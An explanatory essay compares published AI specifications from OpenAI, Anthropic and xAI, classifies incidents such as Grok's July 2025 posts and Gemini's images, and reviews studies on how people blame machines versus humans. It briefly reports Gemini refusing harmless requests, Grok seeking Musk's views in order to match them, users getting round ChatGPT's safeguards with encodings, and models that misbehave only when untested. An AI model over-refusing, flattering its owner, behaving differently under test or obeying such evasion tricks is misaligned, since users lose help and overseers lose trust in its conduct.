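If 80 per cent of raters prefer a balanced answer about inheritance tax to a one-sided one, the balanced answer should score about 1.39 higher, and training pushes the model towards it. If the raters split evenly, the two scores are equal and training doesn't push the model either way, even if the guidelines require balance. The model learns from what raters chose, so the guidelines matter only as far as raters followed them. Ordinary users rate answers without any guidelines. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT overly flattering, and it traced part of the problem to a new training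 signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that changing a system prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update. Because it requires no training, the system prompt is the easiest part of a specification to repair. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because one badly chosen sentence can affect every conversation within hours.

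Several parties may give instructions in the same conversation, so OpenAI ranks the instructions. Its root rules come first, and nobody can override them. System-level rules, which only OpenAI can set, come next, followed by instructions from developers (the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) and then those from users. Guidelines come last, and context can override them without an explicit instruction. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

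OpenAI uses political neutrality as an example of a default that developers can adapt. Suppose a business builds a debate practice app and instructs the model to argue one side as hard as it can. A passionate speech for confiscating all inheritances would follow the specification in that app. ChatGPT would breach the specification if it volunteered the same speech to someone asking about probate. A tester therefore needs to know which instructions were in force. Users often don't know this, and OpenAI notes that they may be unaware of developer or system messages.

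### Delphi and the judgement of the crowd

Before chatbots had long written specifications, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built a moral-judgement system without one. Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in October 2021, took a short description of an act and returned a verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". The researchers trained it on about 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements, compiled from existing datasets. Many of the situations came from Reddit forums and an advice column, and American crowd workers had supplied many of the verdicts. On test questions similar to those in training, human checkers agreed with Delphi more than nine times in ten.

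The researchers also put Delphi online, where people asked it other questions. It judged that being a white man was more morally acceptable than being a black woman. It called a white man walking towards you at night "okay" but a black man doing the same "concerning". It approved of genocide if that made everybody happy. The researchers then added safeguards against racist and sexist verdicts, so Delphi's answers came to reflect their views of what was acceptable as well as the crowd's.

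Zeerak Talat and colleagues replied within weeks in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. Their central objection was that Delphi turned description into prescription. Its training data recorded what certain people thought about certain situations, but its answers looked like rulings on what to do. Jiang's team had presented Delphi as a model of people's judgements, not as an authority, but Talat and colleagues thought that its form undermined this disclaimer. They also objected that pooling judgements hides disagreement, so the majority view of one group of workers can look like a consensus. Their other objection was that nobody can hold such a system to account for its verdicts.

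Delphi probably failed by its own specification too, if the goal was to reproduce the crowd workers' judgements. It is hard to believe that many of them would have endorsed the comparison between white men and black women. More likely, Delphi combined fragments of its training in a way that no worker had approved. But this defence would fail if the workers had held that view, since Delphi would then have done what its makers asked. Talat's objection is to using the crowd as the standard, so it applies in either case.

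OpenAI has since tried to avoid making moral verdicts. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI wants models to follow the ranked instructions even when some people might disagree with the result, and that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for models to pursue on their own. The company still has to decide what a model should say when someone asks about abortion or the shape of the Earth.

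### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ask for

The three developers' published texts differ most on whether a chatbot should offer opinions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The February 2025 revision put more weight on finding the truth. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI asks its models to "seek the truth together" with the user and not to steer anyone with an agenda. According to McKay, in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, OpenAI also treats refusing to discuss a topic as an agenda in itself. Where there are several serious views, OpenAI wants the model to describe them fairly and give each one space in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it.

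The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people of every persuasion. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information in neutral terms on contested questions and not to volunteer opinions on subjects such as abortion. If someone asks directly for its opinion, Claude may say that it has one and decline to share it.

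xAI gives Grok nearly the opposite task. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a copy of the system prompt that a third party posted online, includes an instruction for political questions that force a certain format or a partisan response. Grok may ignore such restrictions and pursue "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". This amounts to permission to refuse the forced-choice questionnaires that researchers have used to measure political opinions. But xAI also wanted Grok to reach a viewpoint. Two days later it added that Grok's answers must come from its own "independent analysis", as the programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog. So if Claude and Grok both announced, unprompted, that the state should confiscate inheritances, Claude would have breached its specification, while Grok might not have, provided that it could show its reasoning.

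The three are closer on settled facts. Anthropic wants Claude to be reticent only on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear, and to state plainly that the Earth is round. OpenAI's rule of proportion has much the same effect, and a revision of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. xAI's prompt permits "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated with empirical evidence, not just anecdotes. That rule is sensible in principle, but xAI also told the model to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media and X users are biased, so the rule's effect depends heavily on what the model accepts as evidence.

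The developers differ more on offensive content. OpenAI's rules of February 2025, listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, ban hateful content aimed at protected groups but put no topic off limits within the bounds of the safety rules. A model may translate a hateful leaflet or explain why it is hateful, but it should not write a new one, even in character. Anthropic reserves its few absolute prohibitions for things like help with mass-casualty weapons. It has none against offensive words, and otherwise leaves Claude to weigh harm against usefulness. It also lists moralising and needless caveats as faults, so a lecture in reply to a coarse joke may depart from the specification too. The political lines in Grok's prompt deal with evidence and bias, and treat giving offence mainly as something Grok should not fear.

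These texts don't settle how a model should treat a well-supported view that few people hold. OpenAI's rule of proportion refers to both acceptance and evidence, so a model could justify giving such a view one sentence because few people accept it, or half the answer because the evidence is strong. Anthropic gives a little more guidance, since it wants Claude to be willing to disagree with experts when it has good reason, but it still prefers reticence on political questions.

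### Sorting real cases

People may object to an answer that follows the specification or welcome one that departs from it, so comparing the answer with the specification is only part of the check. In the table below, "objectionable" means false or harmful, not merely unpopular.

| | Objectionable | Not objectionable |
|---|---|---|
| **As specified** | Grok's conspiracy-theorist persona; Gemini's historical images, if only the written instruction counts | A fair account of both sides of the abortion debate from Claude |
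| **Not as specified** | Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 | Grok's answers that Elon Musk called "woke"; a defensible minority view from a model that should have kept neutral |

The conspiracy theorist is the easiest example to classify. In August 2025, the Grok website exposed the prompts behind several of its characters. According to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*, xAI had told one character to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. Its prompt began by giving it a "wild voice" and describing it as "a crazy conspiracist". A user who chose this character for fun would not be deceived, which lessens the harm. But the claims are false, and the character is working as intended when it makes them.

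#### Grok in July 2025

Grok's praise of Hitler looks like the clearest breach. xAI deleted posts, apologised and changed the prompt, which a company has little reason to do when its product is working as intended. The published instructions, which already included the one about biased media, also seem to support this reading. Many people blamed the posts on the rule allowing politically incorrect claims, but that rule required such claims to be well substantiated. No evidence substantiates praise of Hitler, so the posts broke the rule.

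But the published instructions were not the only ones. In its explanation of 12 July, xAI said that a code update had reactivated old instructions for about 16 hours. One of these was "You tell it like it is and you are not afraid to offend", followed by a reference to people who are politically correct. Others told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values and reinforce hateful remarks already in the thread. The company said it had identified the lines by removing instructions and watching what changed, which is the right kind of experiment. However, outsiders could not repeat it with the real text. Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about offending people and did not find it.

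If xAI's account is right, Grok broke its published specification because it followed an unpublished one. The posts still belong in the bottom left cell, since no one at xAI has defended them as intended. But they fit it less well than the headlines implied, because the fault lay at least as much in the instructions xAI gave Grok, or failed to remove, as in Grok's failure to follow instructions. xAI also kept part of the approach. It removed the "politically incorrect" line from the instructions for Grok's replies on X, but the line appears again in the copy of the Grok 4 prompt dated 13 July, with an added requirement of empirical evidence.

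Two earlier incidents are even harder to classify. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources that call Musk* covers the first, in February 2025, when users found that Grok 3 had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. In May, as PolitiFact recounts, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised change. Grok followed its instructions in the first case and, by xAI's account, in the second. Whether its answers were "as specified" depends on whether one employee can speak for the developer. Outsiders can't check that, and a company under criticism has an obvious motive to deny it.

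#### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024 people asked Google's Gemini for pictures of Swedes or of a nineteenth-century German family and got mainly non-white subjects. The Dispatch also describes pictures of black Founding Fathers and Native American kings of medieval Britain. Gemini refused to imitate the painter Norman Rockwell on the grounds that his work idealised America. Google soon stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called some of Gemini's responses "completely unacceptable".

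Part of the cause was a hidden instruction. When a user asked for a picture, the system silently added a request, worded as if the user had written it, to "explicitly specify different genders and ethnicities if I forgot to do so". Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive who explained the episode on 23 February, gave two reasons. First, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of a footballer or a dog walker may not want every result to be of one ethnicity, but it had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. Second, Gemini had become far more cautious than Google intended and had refused harmless requests.

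Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers followed Google's instruction but were not what Google wanted. A human illustrator given the same instruction would probably have seen that it was not meant for the signing of the Declaration of Independence. Tay's "repeat after me" game had the same weakness. The images belong in the top row if the specification is only the text, and in the bottom row if it includes the purpose behind the text. Including the purpose is better for judging Gemini, since OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. But it also lets Google disown whatever embarrasses it, so any judgement of the company should take the text into account.

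The Dispatch offers a broader explanation, that left-leaning staff passed their politics on to Gemini through the ratings used in training. It bases this mainly on the known politics of technology workers and the pattern of Gemini's text answers, and it leaves open whether Google intended this. The hidden instruction is much stronger evidence about the images because it directly explains the odd results. Nobody has published the rater guidelines that could settle whether the Dispatch's explanation holds for the text answers, which included a comparison between Hitler and a conservative activist.

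#### Unwanted but defensible answers

The bottom-right cell, for reasonable answers that the model's owner did not want, gets less attention because such answers rarely make headlines. Musk promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. When the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained that Grok was giving him woke answers, Musk replied that it had been trained on the internet, which was "overrun with woke nonsense", according to TechCentral. In June 2025 Grok told a user that political violence from the American right had been more frequent and deadly than violence from the left since 2016. Musk called this a "major fail" and said that Grok was parroting the legacy media. Grok's answer is open to dispute, particularly over which attacks to count, but it is a defensible summary of published research.

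This case is an imperfect example because the answers that annoyed Musk were mostly conventional, so the model departed from its owner's opinions and not from the majority's. For an example of a minority view, suppose a developer wants its model to be neutral on taxation, but the model keeps arguing, politely and with sources, that the state should confiscate all inheritances. The model has failed by the standard of specification but not by the standard of truth, and any harm is slight unless it is quietly pressing the same view on millions of people. The developer has good reason to fix the model, but a critic who calls the opinion itself a defect would have to say the same of a professor who argues for it.

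### Alignment and inoffensiveness

People who work on AI safety usually call a model's match with its developer's wishes *alignment*, but the public has come to associate the word with politeness. Two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Paul Christiano (2022) objected to this association in *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*. He used alignment to mean the technical problem of building systems that try to do what their designer wants. Solving that problem would let developers decide, perhaps differently, whether their chatbots write sexual content or comment on politics, but it would not settle which decision is right.

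Christiano worried that if companies used alignment techniques to make their chatbots bland and presented the result as the great success of alignment, people who disliked bland chatbots might turn against alignment research as a whole. He put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at 10 to 20 per cent, and thought this research could reduce it. He preferred to present the research through applications that nearly everyone could support, such as "not doubling down on lies".

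He listed offensive output as a failure of alignment, alongside ChatGPT's tendency to invent facts, in cases where the company "would prefer otherwise". On his account, an insult is a failure of alignment only if the developer did not want it, and then for the same reason as any other unwanted output.

Other people who feared advanced AI drew a more alarming lesson from ChatGPT's offensive answers that month, though they were not replying to Christiano. OpenAI had tried very hard to stop ChatGPT from saying anything racist, but users got round its best methods within days. Some of their tricks would never have worked on a person, such as putting a request in a computer encoding or opening it with a line of code. Penalising one kind of bad answer could also encourage another, since a model that learned to avoid offence might dodge the question of whether men are taller than women on average.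 The same inability to prevent a particular behaviour would matter far more in a system where a single failure would be disastrous, so the argument does not depend on how much anyone minds racist remarks.

The two positions are compatible. Christiano distinguishes the ability to control a system from the choice of what to do with it, and the other argument is that unwanted offensive answers are evidence that developers lack the ability. The positions differ on how much to emphasize racist chatbots in public. On the second view, people who want less racist AI and people who fear extinction should work together, because both need developers to gain control of their systems. Christiano feared that associating the two concerns too closely would make alignment look like a political project. Stephen Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, accepted the warning about a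 backlash but rejected any general separation between work on catastrophic risks and present ones.

A reader of Christiano's post raised a harder objection. If only a few companies can afford to train the best models, they could give all of them the same ideology, and better alignment would make this easier. Christiano answered that a company that put its own preferences above its customers' would probably be breaking the law and would become a political target. He thought that people who feared AI would help their opponents should resist its development rather than hope that nobody could control it. His legal claim is doubtful, at least as a general rule, because companies may usually sell products with a point of view. Musk, for example, has used Grok's outlook to promote it. Christiano's argument against hoping for uncontrollable AI is stronger, because a system that nobody controls would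 not reliably be neutral either.

#### What the cases say about control

The "woke" answers support Christiano's distinction best. They offended few people outside Musk's circle, but they were a failure of control because Musk disliked them, said so in public and still had trouble getting rid of them. Anyone who looked for alignment failures only among offensive outputs would have missed them. The conspiracy-theorist persona is the opposite case, since xAI had asked for its false claims and more control would only have made the character more convincing.

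The July posts and Gemini's images show companies failing to get what they wanted, as the argument about control predicts. But by the companies' own accounts, both models followed their instructions closely, and the people who wrote those instructions or left them in place didn't foresee the result. This differs from a user tricking ChatGPT into doing something its training was meant to prevent, and it calls for a different remedy. Better testing of prompts might have caught Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers before release, but it would do little against a model that has learned to misbehave only when nobody is testing it.

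OpenAI's list of risks distinguishes between pursuing the wrong objective, making a mistake while pursuing the right one, and causing harm by following a harmful instruction. The first category includes misunderstood tasks, such as when a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files. Gemini's images fit this category. The conspiracy theorist fits the third, as do the July posts for the most part. Christiano defines alignment by what a system is *trying* to do, so he could describe Gemini as aligned but poor at understanding its task. The label matters little, as long as critics who cite the images as proof that AI is uncontrollable recognize that Gemini followed its instructions very literally.

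One fault that xAI reported in July 2025 fits neither argument easily. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it sometimes reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI but was a product of xAI, then searched for what Musk or the company had said so that it could match their views. Grok was apparently trying to please its owner, but xAI called this an issue and changed the prompt. A model can therefore have the right general aim, in Christiano's sense, and still misjudge what its developer wants on a particular point. The experiments on emergent misalignment better support the argument about control, because narrow training in those experiments produced hostility that nobody had asked for.

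### When the specification is at fault

A specification can be wrong, as the prompt for the conspiracy theorist obviously is, and it can also serve the company's interests at the user's expense. One of the three goals at the start of OpenAI's Model Spec is to protect the company "from legal and reputational harm". A rule with that purpose will often serve the public interest too. But if a model declined to discuss a lawsuit against its maker, for instance, showing that it had followed such a rule would not show that its answer was good. OpenAI has pledged not to use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, but users have to take the company's word for it because they do not normally see those messages.

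A specification can also leave a question unanswered, since no document covers every contested question in every country. OpenAI acknowledges that the public Model Spec may omit details. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* predicts that Anthropic's text will turn out to be unclear or underspecified in places, and criticizes Anthropic for not explaining who has to approve changes. If the text doesn't answer a question, there is no way to tell whether the model conformed to it, and a critic has to appeal to truth, harm or legitimacy to call the output a failure.

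Contradictions are common because developers want models to be helpful, truthful and inoffensive, and a question about group differences can set each of these aims against the others. When two root principles conflict, OpenAI says the model should default to inaction. This is cautious, but in a conversation inaction usually means refusing to answer, and OpenAI elsewhere treats refusing to engage with a topic as a way of steering the user. Developers can look for such conflicts by testing. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. These tests can show where a model departs from the Spec, but a perfect score would not show whether the Spec was right.

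The developer can also change the specification. OpenAI's release notes list four revisions of the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and a system prompt can change overnight. A tester should compare an answer with the version in force when the model gave it. Otherwise, a company could turn a failure into a success by editing the specification. If xAI had responded to the July posts by rewriting its rules to permit them, Grok would have conformed to those rules from then on, but the posts would have been just as false and hateful.

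## How people judge the same conduct in machines and in humans

Most people react to an offensive answer from a chatbot without checking it against the developer's specification. Psychologists have studied whether people react differently to a machine than to a person. They usually write a short story about misconduct, tell half the participants that a person did it and the other half that a machine did, and compare their answers. Most of the stories are about hiring, accidents or sabotage, and only a few are about speech.

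### Outrage at a sexist algorithm

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies on hiring, with about 3,570 participants who passed the attention checks. In the main scenario, a technology company gets many applications from women but hires almost none. An audit traces this to the first stage of selection, where either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm rates women lower than men. In one study, 770 Americans rated their anger, outrage and disgust at the discrimination from 0 to 100. The average was 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. Bigman and colleagues call this gap the *algorithmic outrage deficit*.

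Psychologists usually express the size of such a gap as Cohen's d:

d = difference between the two averages ÷ standard deviation

The effect size (d) was 0.42, which means that a randomly chosen participant who read about the specialist would be more outraged than one who read about the algorithm about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ. The difference in outrage is therefore modest, and people were still quite outraged at the algorithm.

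Bigman and colleagues expected the deficit because people tend not to think of an algorithm as prejudiced. Before the questions on outrage, participants had rated how far the specialist or the algorithm was sexist, disliked women and so on. The specialist scored 75 and the algorithm 59, a difference of 15.3 points before rounding. For the same kind of decision-maker, each extra point of perceived prejudice went with 0.85 points more outrage, so perceived prejudice accounts for a gap of about

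15.3 × 0.85 ≈ 13 points

The actual gap in outrage was 12.3 points, so perceived prejudice can account for all of it. But this is a correlation, because the researchers did not control how prejudiced the algorithm seemed.

In a later study of 783 people, Bigman and colleagues varied what participants knew about an algorithm's programmers. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage was 5.85 at a human and 5.52 at an algorithm of unknown origin. It rose to 5.83 when the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, and fell to 4.96 when it came from a company that women ran and that paid both sexes equally. This is better evidence, although participants may just have been angry at the sexist company. To avoid that problem, the researchers described the same algorithm to 737 other people either as a calculating tool or as something with human-like tastes and opinions. The human-like description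 raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100, but outrage stayed at 52. The researchers suggest that people also trust and forgive human-like machines more, which cancelled any increase in outrage. That may be right, but they proposed it after their prediction had failed.

The deficit itself appeared in all five of their replications, which covered race, age and sex discrimination, with effect sizes (d) between 0.26 and 0.80. The smallest effect came from by far the largest sample, 1,503 people in the United Kingdom, so the true effect is probably nearer the low end. Ignorance of technology does not seem to explain the deficit, because among 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger one.

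### Wrong acts and blameworthy agents

Outrage mixes a judgement of the act with a judgement of whoever did it. Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, asked about these judgements separately. They adapted 18 stories of human misconduct to make a machine the culprit, covering six kinds of wrong: harm, unfairness, betrayal, subversion of authority, degradation and oppression.

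Several of these stories are about speech. In the harm category, a weight-loss kiosk tells a woman how fat she looks in her jeans, and a website tells another woman that she looks like an overweight bulldog. In all three betrayal stories, a robot expresses an opinion. A robot mascot boos its own school's team, an American-made robot tells foreigners that the US is an evil force, and an American university's talking robot agrees with a foreign dictator who denounces the country.

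Maninger and Shank had 135 people judge the machines in their first study and compared the results with older ratings of the original human stories. Their second study is more reliable because it randomly assigned 281 people to human or machine versions with nearly identical wording. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the acts almost as wrong when machines did them (3.41 on average) as when humans did (3.56), but they blamed the machines much less (2.34, compared with 3.88). They thought the humans had acted intentionally in 82 per cent of cases, compared with 44 per cent for the machines.

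Harm and subversion were the two kinds of wrong that people judged less serious from a machine in both studies, though most people still found neither acceptable. The difference was largest for subversion, which included a robot turning its back while its user questions its work. In the second study, 39 per cent saw nothing morally wrong when a machine behaved like this, compared with 18 per cent when a person did. In the first study, 10 per cent saw nothing wrong with harmful acts by a machine, compared with under 1 per cent for those by a person.

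Betrayal also seemed less wrong from a machine in the first study, but this difference disappeared in the second. A change of human speaker in the dictator story may be one reason. The original speaker was a Hollywood star, and about two thirds of people classed the remark as a betrayal. Maninger and Shank replaced the star with a university's top professor to match their robot, and the share fell to 44 per cent, mainly because more people saw nothing wrong with the remark. So how harshly people seem to judge a machine's unpopular opinion depends on which human the researchers compare it with. Each version of a story had fewer than 50 ratings, so the results are more reliable for the six categories than for the kiosk or robot story alone.

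*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger project that also included offensive content. It presented dozens of scenarios to 5,904 people in the United States, and about 150 to 200 people judged each version. In three scenarios, a company commissions an advert from a marketer or an AI system, and the result shocks and outrages part of the public. In others, a comedian or a piece of comedy software writes an obscene sketch about God and the devil, and an artist or an algorithm devises a performance in which actors crawl naked and urinate on stage.

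Participants thought the humans had acted more intentionally than the machines, but they disliked the human and machine advertisers about equally and found neither more immoral. Moral judgements of the human and the machine also did not differ much for the sketch or the performance. However, people judged a human songwriter who plagiarised lyrics slightly more harshly than a machine that did the same. Offensive content may therefore bother people more or less regardless of its author's intentions, while unfair conduct may seem worse to them when it is intentional.

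The book concludes that people judge a machine's actions mainly by the harm they perceive, and a human's by both harm and intention. This would explain why people excuse humans more readily than machines after an accident, but judge humans more harshly for deliberate unfairness. Two other studies fit less well with the conclusion about machines. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), by Stuart and Kneer, people blamed a robot less when its decision caused harm than when it did not, whereas harm tended to increase the blame for humans and companies. Stuart and Kneer think that when something bad happens, people look for a human to hold responsible instead of the robot. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that perceived harm had only a small effect on how much people blamed an AI system. These results conflict with the book's conclusion less than they appear to, because both studies measured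 blame, and a more harmful act can seem worse without the machine seeming more to blame.

Machines do not always receive less blame than humans. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) found that people blamed robots more than humans for the same moral advice. When the advice was to do nothing, the average blame was 5.26 for the robot and 3.39 for the human. When it was to act, the averages were 4.16 and 3.30, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps people expect a machine adviser to be competent, and so see bad advice as a failure at its job. This exception matters for chatbots because people often ask them for advice.

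### Where the rest of the blame goes

If people blame the machine less, they may blame its owner more, or they may blame everyone less. Bigman and colleagues measured 458 people's outrage at companies. Before participants heard of any discrimination, they were more outraged at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm (24 out of 100) than at one that used a specialist (11). After they heard of it, the figures were 65 and 60, which is not a significant difference. Outrage rose less for the company with the algorithm only because it had started higher, so the algorithm gave the company no real protection.

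Results on other measures were more favorable to the company. In another study, 211 people compared a firm that used an algorithm with one that used a specialist. Those who read that both firms hired few women rated the firm with the algorithm slightly less negatively (54 against 60). The others read that both firms hired unusually many women, and they showed a *praise* deficit, rating the firm with the algorithm less positively (42 against 51). In the last of the eight studies, 225 men read that rejected women were suing the company. They put its legal liability at 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had rated the women, and at 67 when a specialist had (d = 0.61). This gap is large, but the researchers had told the men that the lawsuit required proof of intentional prejudice, so the result shows that people see less intent behind an algorithm's decision. They might still want the company to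 pay under a rule that did not require intent.

Hidalgo and colleagues asked who was more responsible for the shocking adverts, the creator or the company, and who should respond to the public. Both answers shifted towards the company when the creator was an AI system. They point out that a manager who delegates to an employee can later blame the employee, and using a machine removes this protection. Their finding is compatible with the lower liability in Bigman's study. People may see less ill will in a company that uses an algorithm and still expect that company to answer for the result, since nobody else can.

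Cui, in *Blame the Bot?*, found a similar shift in an experiment that included hateful language. The 224 participants, half of them white, read about biased hiring decisions by a human called Tod Smith or an AI called TodSMith. The wording was otherwise the same. Some versions contained racial slurs, while others gave a neutral-sounding but unfair reason. People blamed the human more than the AI, especially when the bias was blatant, and they blamed AI trainers more when the decision came from an AI. The second result is expected, because an AI trainer has little to do with a human's decision. Cui's summary gives significance levels but no effect sizes. The experiment also doesn't show how people judge slurs alone, because the slurs accompanied a decision about someone's job.

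People may assign more of the blame to a machine if they think it has a mind. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested this in three studies, using stories based on real incidents. In one story, a photo app labels pictures of African Americans as gorillas. The 180 participants in the first study divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind on a 7-point scale, the AI's share rose by about 4 percentage points and the company's fell by about 3.

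Joo then gave the AI a name and hobbies for some participants and, in one version, a dog and a favourite film, which made them blame it more. In the second study, where 163 people rated each party separately, the extra blame for the AI did not reduce anyone else's. In the third, 101 people again had to make the shares add up to 100 per cent, and the company's share fell (d = 0.34). Joo calls this scapegoating, but the 100 per cent rule may partly explain it, because a larger share for one party has to come from another. The third study also used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-tailed tests, neither the result for the AI nor the result for the company would have reached the usual significance threshold.

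In all three studies, people blamed the AI less than the humans involved, even when it had a personality. Joo did not test how people judge a person who commits the same wrong, so these results show what makes people blame an AI more, but not whether they hold it to a different standard. The results also differ from Bigman's experiment, where making the algorithm human-like did not change outrage. Blame and outrage are separate measures, and a friendly personality might increase blame while softening outrage.

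### One machine's misconduct and the reputation of the rest

When a person behaves badly, observers sometimes think less of that person's group, an effect psychologists call *moral spillover*. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) compared this effect for machines and humans. In its story, an office assistant deliberately downloads malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues get into trouble as a result. In a neutral version, the assistant downloads ordinary software and the day passes normally. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do various immoral things.

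In the first study, with 720 Americans, the assistant was either a chatbot or a human personal assistant. The sabotage worsened opinions of chatbot assistants in general by 1.19 points and of human assistants in general by 0.82 points, but the difference between the two effects was not significant.

In the second study, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. The results now differed:

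| Expected immoral conduct (1 to 7) | After neutral conduct | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

One AI's sabotage raised suspicion of all AIs by more than a point, while a human's sabotage barely changed opinions of humanity. Manoli and colleagues describe this as a double standard that judges AIs more harshly. Their description fits the size of the change, but even after the sabotage, participants expected less immoral conduct from AIs than from humans. People also know many humans and belong to the group themselves, so they learn little from one more bad example.

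Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much alike and humans as varied. They did not test this directly, and between the studies they changed the name, the breadth of the groups, and whether each participant rated both groups. An earlier series of 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues gives the explanation some support. They found that an algorithm's mistakes in government welfare programmes damaged opinions of other algorithms more than a human's mistakes damaged opinions of other people.

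Judgements of the individual assistant are less clear. According to the text of *The AI Double Standard*, participants judged the individual AI more harshly than the human in the first study and less harshly in the second. But the averages printed for the first study show the opposite, with the chatbot's rating for immoral conduct rising from 2.63 to 4.53 after the sabotage and the human's from 2.67 to 5.30. In the second study, the AI saboteur scored 5.17 and the human 5.58. If these figures are correct, people judged the individual human more harshly both times, which fits most of the findings on blame. People can therefore judge an AI less harshly than a human for the same conduct, even when the AI does more damage to the reputation of other AIs than the human does to that of other humans.

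### Agreement with biased statements

People might also believe a machine's biased remark. Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) recruited 122 Spanish speakers for *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, and 116 completed two rounds five days apart. Participants rated their agreement with 20 stereotypes taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions, such as "Men suppress their feelings", and with 20 statements by human authors about established facts, such as women's smaller share of powerful positions. They were told nothing about the sources in one condition, and in another they were told that AI had generated some of the statements.

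Knowing that some of the material came from AI made no difference to participants' agreement with the stereotypes. The median was 3 out of 5, the neutral point, in both conditions. Participants took about 0.3 seconds longer over the factual statements when they knew about the AI material, but their answers did not change significantly.

Serrano and colleagues conclude that AI-generated content may receive less scrutiny than human writing, but their design does not support this. Participants never knew which statements came from AI, so they could not treat those differently. No condition attributed the statements to a person, so the experiment only compared a vague warning with no warning. All the stereotypes came from AI and all the facts from humans, so the experiment could not separate reactions to the source from reactions to the content. The main comparison also used only 58 people who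 had seen both conditions, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

The study also uses a different measure from the other experiments. Whether participants agree that men suppress their feelings doesn't show whether they think a chatbot would be wrong to say so, or whom they would blame. At most, the study suggests that a general notice about AI does little to change how people rate stereotypes, so such notices may not make readers more wary.

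### From hiring and sabotage to speech

Most of these results stop conflicting once they are sorted by what people were judging and by the question they answered:

| Object of judgement | Measure | Machine compared with human | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act or remark | Wrongness | About equal for shocking adverts | Hidalgo and colleagues |
| | Wrongness | Lower for harm, including insults; equal for disloyal opinions when closely matched | Maninger and Shank |
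| | Outrage | Lower for biased hiring | Bigman and colleagues |
| The individual agent | Blame | Much lower across six kinds of wrong | Maninger and Shank |
| | Blame | Higher for moral advice | *I Need Your Advice...* |
| The company | Responsibility | Higher for shocking adverts | *How Humans Judge Machines* |
| | Liability for intentional bias | Lower | Bigman and colleagues |
| The whole group | Expected misconduct | Rises more for AIs than for humans | Manoli and colleagues |

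People seem to judge how wrong a remark is mostly by what it says, and how much to blame the speaker mostly by what they think about the speaker's mind. Moral advice is the clearest exception. Outside moral advice, how far this pattern applies to chatbots depends on the kind of remark.

The difference in blame between people and machines may be larger for hateful speech than for hiring. A manager who rejects a woman may have had an innocent reason, so observers have to guess at the motive. They have much less doubt about the motive of a person who uses a racial slur, but many people will assume that a chatbot that uses one has only repeated something from its training. This reasoning fits Cui's finding that the gap was widest for blatant bias, and it fits the reaction to Tay, when many people blamed its users.

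Bigman's explanation is less useful for opinions that are merely unpopular. If a chatbot says that the state should confiscate all inheritances, it has not discriminated against anyone, so there is no prejudice for people to find or overlook. The experiments on disloyal robots and shocking adverts are better comparisons, and they suggest that people would object to the opinion about equally whoever expressed it. But they measured how much participants disliked or blamed the speaker and how wrong they thought the conduct was. They did not measure whether participants thought the speaker was entitled to the opinion, which people often grant a human and can grant even when they think the opinion is wrong.

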